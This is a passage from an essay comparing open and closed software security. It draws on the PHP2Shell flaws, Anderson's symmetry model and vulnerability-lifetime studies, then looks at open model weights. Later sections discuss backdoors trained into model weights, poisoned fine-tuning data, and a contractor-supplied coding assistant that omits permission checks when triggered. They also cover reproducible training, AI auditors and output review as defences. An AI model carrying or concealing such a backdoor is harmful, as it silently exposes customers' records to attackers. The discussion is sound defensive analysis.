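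Both sides have a point. Attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), so the embargo was no longer keeping the flaws from everybody. But while the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials hadn't seen one succeed. The next day, dozens of experts gave much the same account in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) and said most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

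Attackers succeeded on 24 October, when they ran commands on a researcher's three decoy servers. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*, notes that the decoys' settings favoured the attack. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited but named no victims. The security company Dream said that a separate chain of attacks had taken over 25 servers. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), the suspects were linked to China and had help from AI.

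This is far less damage than people had feared, and by December Irei (2026) had asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives much of the credit to the embargo, which let the largest hosting companies prepare their updates early. But Whittaker also says the flaws were hard to exploit, and we can't tell from one incident how much each factor mattered.

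The danger also continued after the embargo ended. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a survey that found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, ran versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. In November PHP repaired seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) says one of them resulted from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell.

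### Anderson's symmetry argument

Openness helped people find the PHP flaws, but it would have helped an attacker with the same AI tools just as much. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, showed in 2002 that under simple assumptions these two effects cancel out exactly.

Suppose each flaw has its own rate, *r*, at which an hour of testing finds it. Testers fix whatever they find. The chance that a flaw survives *t* hours of testing is *e*^(−*rt*), so it adds *re*^(−*rt*) to the rate at which people will find flaws from then on. Easy flaws add little because they have probably gone, and very hard ones add little because they seldom turn up. If a program has flaws at every level of difficulty, spread evenly over many powers of ten, the contributions add up to a simple total:

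rate of finding flaws ≈ *K*/*t*

*K* is a constant that depends on how many flaws the program started with. Doubling the testing only halves the rate.

Now suppose that hiding the code makes every search *λ* times slower. The defenders' *t* hours of testing are worth only *t*/*λ*, so they leave more flaws behind, and the rate rises to *λK*/*t* for each hour of full-speed searching. But attackers are slower too, and an hour of their work is worth only 1/*λ* of a full-speed hour. The rate at which they find flaws is therefore:

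(*λK*/*t*) × (1/*λ*) = *K*/*t*

This is the rate they would have had with open code.

Take *K* = 20, *λ* = 4 and 10,000 hours of testing by the developer's staff. The first two rows of this table show Anderson's result, and the other two change one assumption each:

| Who can read the code | Value of the defenders' testing | Attackers' speed | Time for attackers to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
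| Everyone | 10,000 hours | Full | 500 hours |
| Nobody | 2,500 hours | One quarter | 500 hours |
| Only the developer's staff | 10,000 hours | One quarter | 2,000 hours |
| Everyone, and outsiders add 40,000 hours of testing | 50,000 hours | Full | 2,500 hours |

Ordinary closed software resembles the third row, because a company can read its own code. Publishing that code makes the software safer only if it multiplies the useful testing by more than *λ*. With these numbers, outsiders would have to contribute more than 30,000 hours. Many people used OpenSSL before Heartbleed, but few seem to have read its code, so openness may have helped attackers without adding much testing.

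Anderson meant the result as a baseline, and expected the interesting cases to be those where something breaks the symmetry. The record of open software suggests several:

- Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix. PHP's developers had part of the answer for two years.
- Attackers may look in different places. If defenders test the login page and attackers test the file converter, the defenders' hours remove few of the flaws that matter.
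- A developer may fix faults faster when customers can see them, or may depend on volunteers who have no time.
- Someone who planted a flaw doesn't have to search for it. Hiding the code then slows only the defenders.

Anderson's argument is about honest mistakes, so it gives no reason to think that secrecy is harmless when someone like Jia Tan has planted the flaw.

### Comparisons of open and closed software

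Measurements haven't settled whether open or closed software is safer. In 2011 Guido Schryen compared the published flaws of 17 open and closed packages and found that the speed of fixes depended more on the particular developer's policy than on whether the code was public.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in products from Google and others, published a more recent comparison in 2022. Over the previous three years, Linux developers had taken an average of 25 days to fix the flaws it reported, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. This is some evidence that a well-staffed open project can fix flaws quickly. But Project Zero chose what to examine, reported far fewer flaws in Linux than in Apple's or Microsoft's products, and did not measure how long flaws had existed before anyone found them.

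Alexopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated that flaws in large open projects stayed in the code for about four years on average before anyone fixed them. The figure was about two years for Chromium, the browser behind Google Chrome, and about seven for OpenSSL. Both are open, so something else must explain the difference, and Google's money is an obvious candidate. Outsiders can't easily make the same measurement for closed software, because they can't see when a flaw entered the code. Counts of published flaws are also hard to interpret, since a low count may mean that the software is good or that few people have looked.

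### Weights are a poor kind of source code

Programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run, so they name things, add comments, and divide the program into parts with separate jobs. Once someone pointed out the Heartbleed error, any competent programmer could see that the missing check was a mistake. Nobody writes a model's weights, so they have no names or comments to guide a reader and no line that is plainly wrong.

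Jia Tan hid the xz payload in the only files of an open project that reviewers couldn't read, and all of a model's weights are unreadable in the same way. The xz backdoor also slowed logins, which Freund noticed. A backdoor trained into the weights of an ordinary neural network would add no delay, because the network does the same multiplications for each token whatever its weights are.

Publishing the training data and code along with the weights would make a model more like open-source software. Anyone could then search the data for odd examples. Longpre and colleagues found that most downloads are now of models whose training data outsiders have not seen.

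With open software, readers can also check that the code they reviewed is the code they are running. Computers run a compiled version, which is as hard to read as model weights. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so people can compare hashes. This wouldn't have stopped the xz attack by itself, because the release archive was part of the source, and compiling it would have produced the same backdoor every time. Someone also had to compare the archive with the public repository.

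Training is much harder to repeat exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and a tiny difference early in training affects every later step. Engineers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training. Even then, few people could afford to repeat a leading developer's training run to check it.

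For a small fine-tuning job, the payments company could ask the contractor for the data, code, random numbers and exact hardware settings, and pay another firm to run the job again. If the two resulting files match, the contractor delivered what those inputs produce. The company would still have to check the data for poisoned examples.

### When the fix arrives

Open-weight models differ most from open software in the last step of coordinated disclosure, which is the fix. A programmer could repair Heartbleed by changing a few lines and leaving the rest of OpenSSL alone. A developer who learns of a weakness in a model's weights usually has to train the model further, which may change other behaviour and may not remove the weakness. Customers who fine-tuned the old weights then have to fine-tune the new ones and test them again. Many won't do this, just as many websites still run versions of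 PHP that no longer receive fixes.

People with old copies of software and people with old copies of a model also have different motives. Almost everyone who runs a website with PHP wants the flaw gone, even if they are slow to fix it, but someone who downloaded a model because its safeguards were easy to remove wants to keep it that way. The developer can't recall the weights, and publishing a fix may show that person which older version to look for.

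This is a strong reason not to rely on the software practice of publishing first and repairing later when the danger is misuse by whoever holds a copy. The objection doesn't apply to openness in the contractor's case, because the company wants a clean model and will install one if it learns of the problem.

### AI auditors

AI has largely overcome an old objection to relying on the public to find flaws in open code, which was that hardly anyone had time to look. Using AI, Calif took twelve days to turn a problem that human experts had argued about since 2024 into a working attack. Chainguard, given a hint, did it in one night.

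Both attackers and defenders can buy this help, so in Anderson's model it would make no difference in the long run, but the transition is more dangerous. Suppose AI lets everyone search 100 times faster. Defenders have tested the open program in the table for 10,000 hours at the old speed, and attackers who used to need 500 hours to find a flaw now need five. To raise that back to 500, the defenders must test for another 9,900 hours at the new speed. A hundred copies of an AI system could do that in just over four days if somebody paid for them, but the defenders would have to start before the attackers.

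Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. The PHP Foundation says its security team published 15 flaws between July and mid-October, and also handled over 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every patch. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. An open project with many AI auditors and too few people to fix what they find may be worse off for a while than one that nobody examined.

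AI could still strengthen the case for publishing code. Secrecy protects software by making attackers work from the compiled version, so if AI becomes good at reading that version, *λ* falls and secrecy protects less. Outside testing would also take less work, so even an obscure project might get some.

AI auditors can't yet check model weights as reliably as they can check source code. An AI auditor that finds a flaw in PHP can prove it by breaking into a test server. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra caught most of the backdoored models but could almost never confirm that an unaltered one was clean. More auditors of the same kind would probably have the same blind spots.

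The payments company does have an advantage because its assistant writes source code. The backdoor may be unreadable in the weights, but whenever it activates, the assistant produces code that lacks a permission check, and people and AI auditors can read that code. The company could have an unrelated model review everything the assistant writes before anyone uses it. That model wouldn't need to be told about "legacy billing", only to check that any function showing customers' records verifies who is asking for them.
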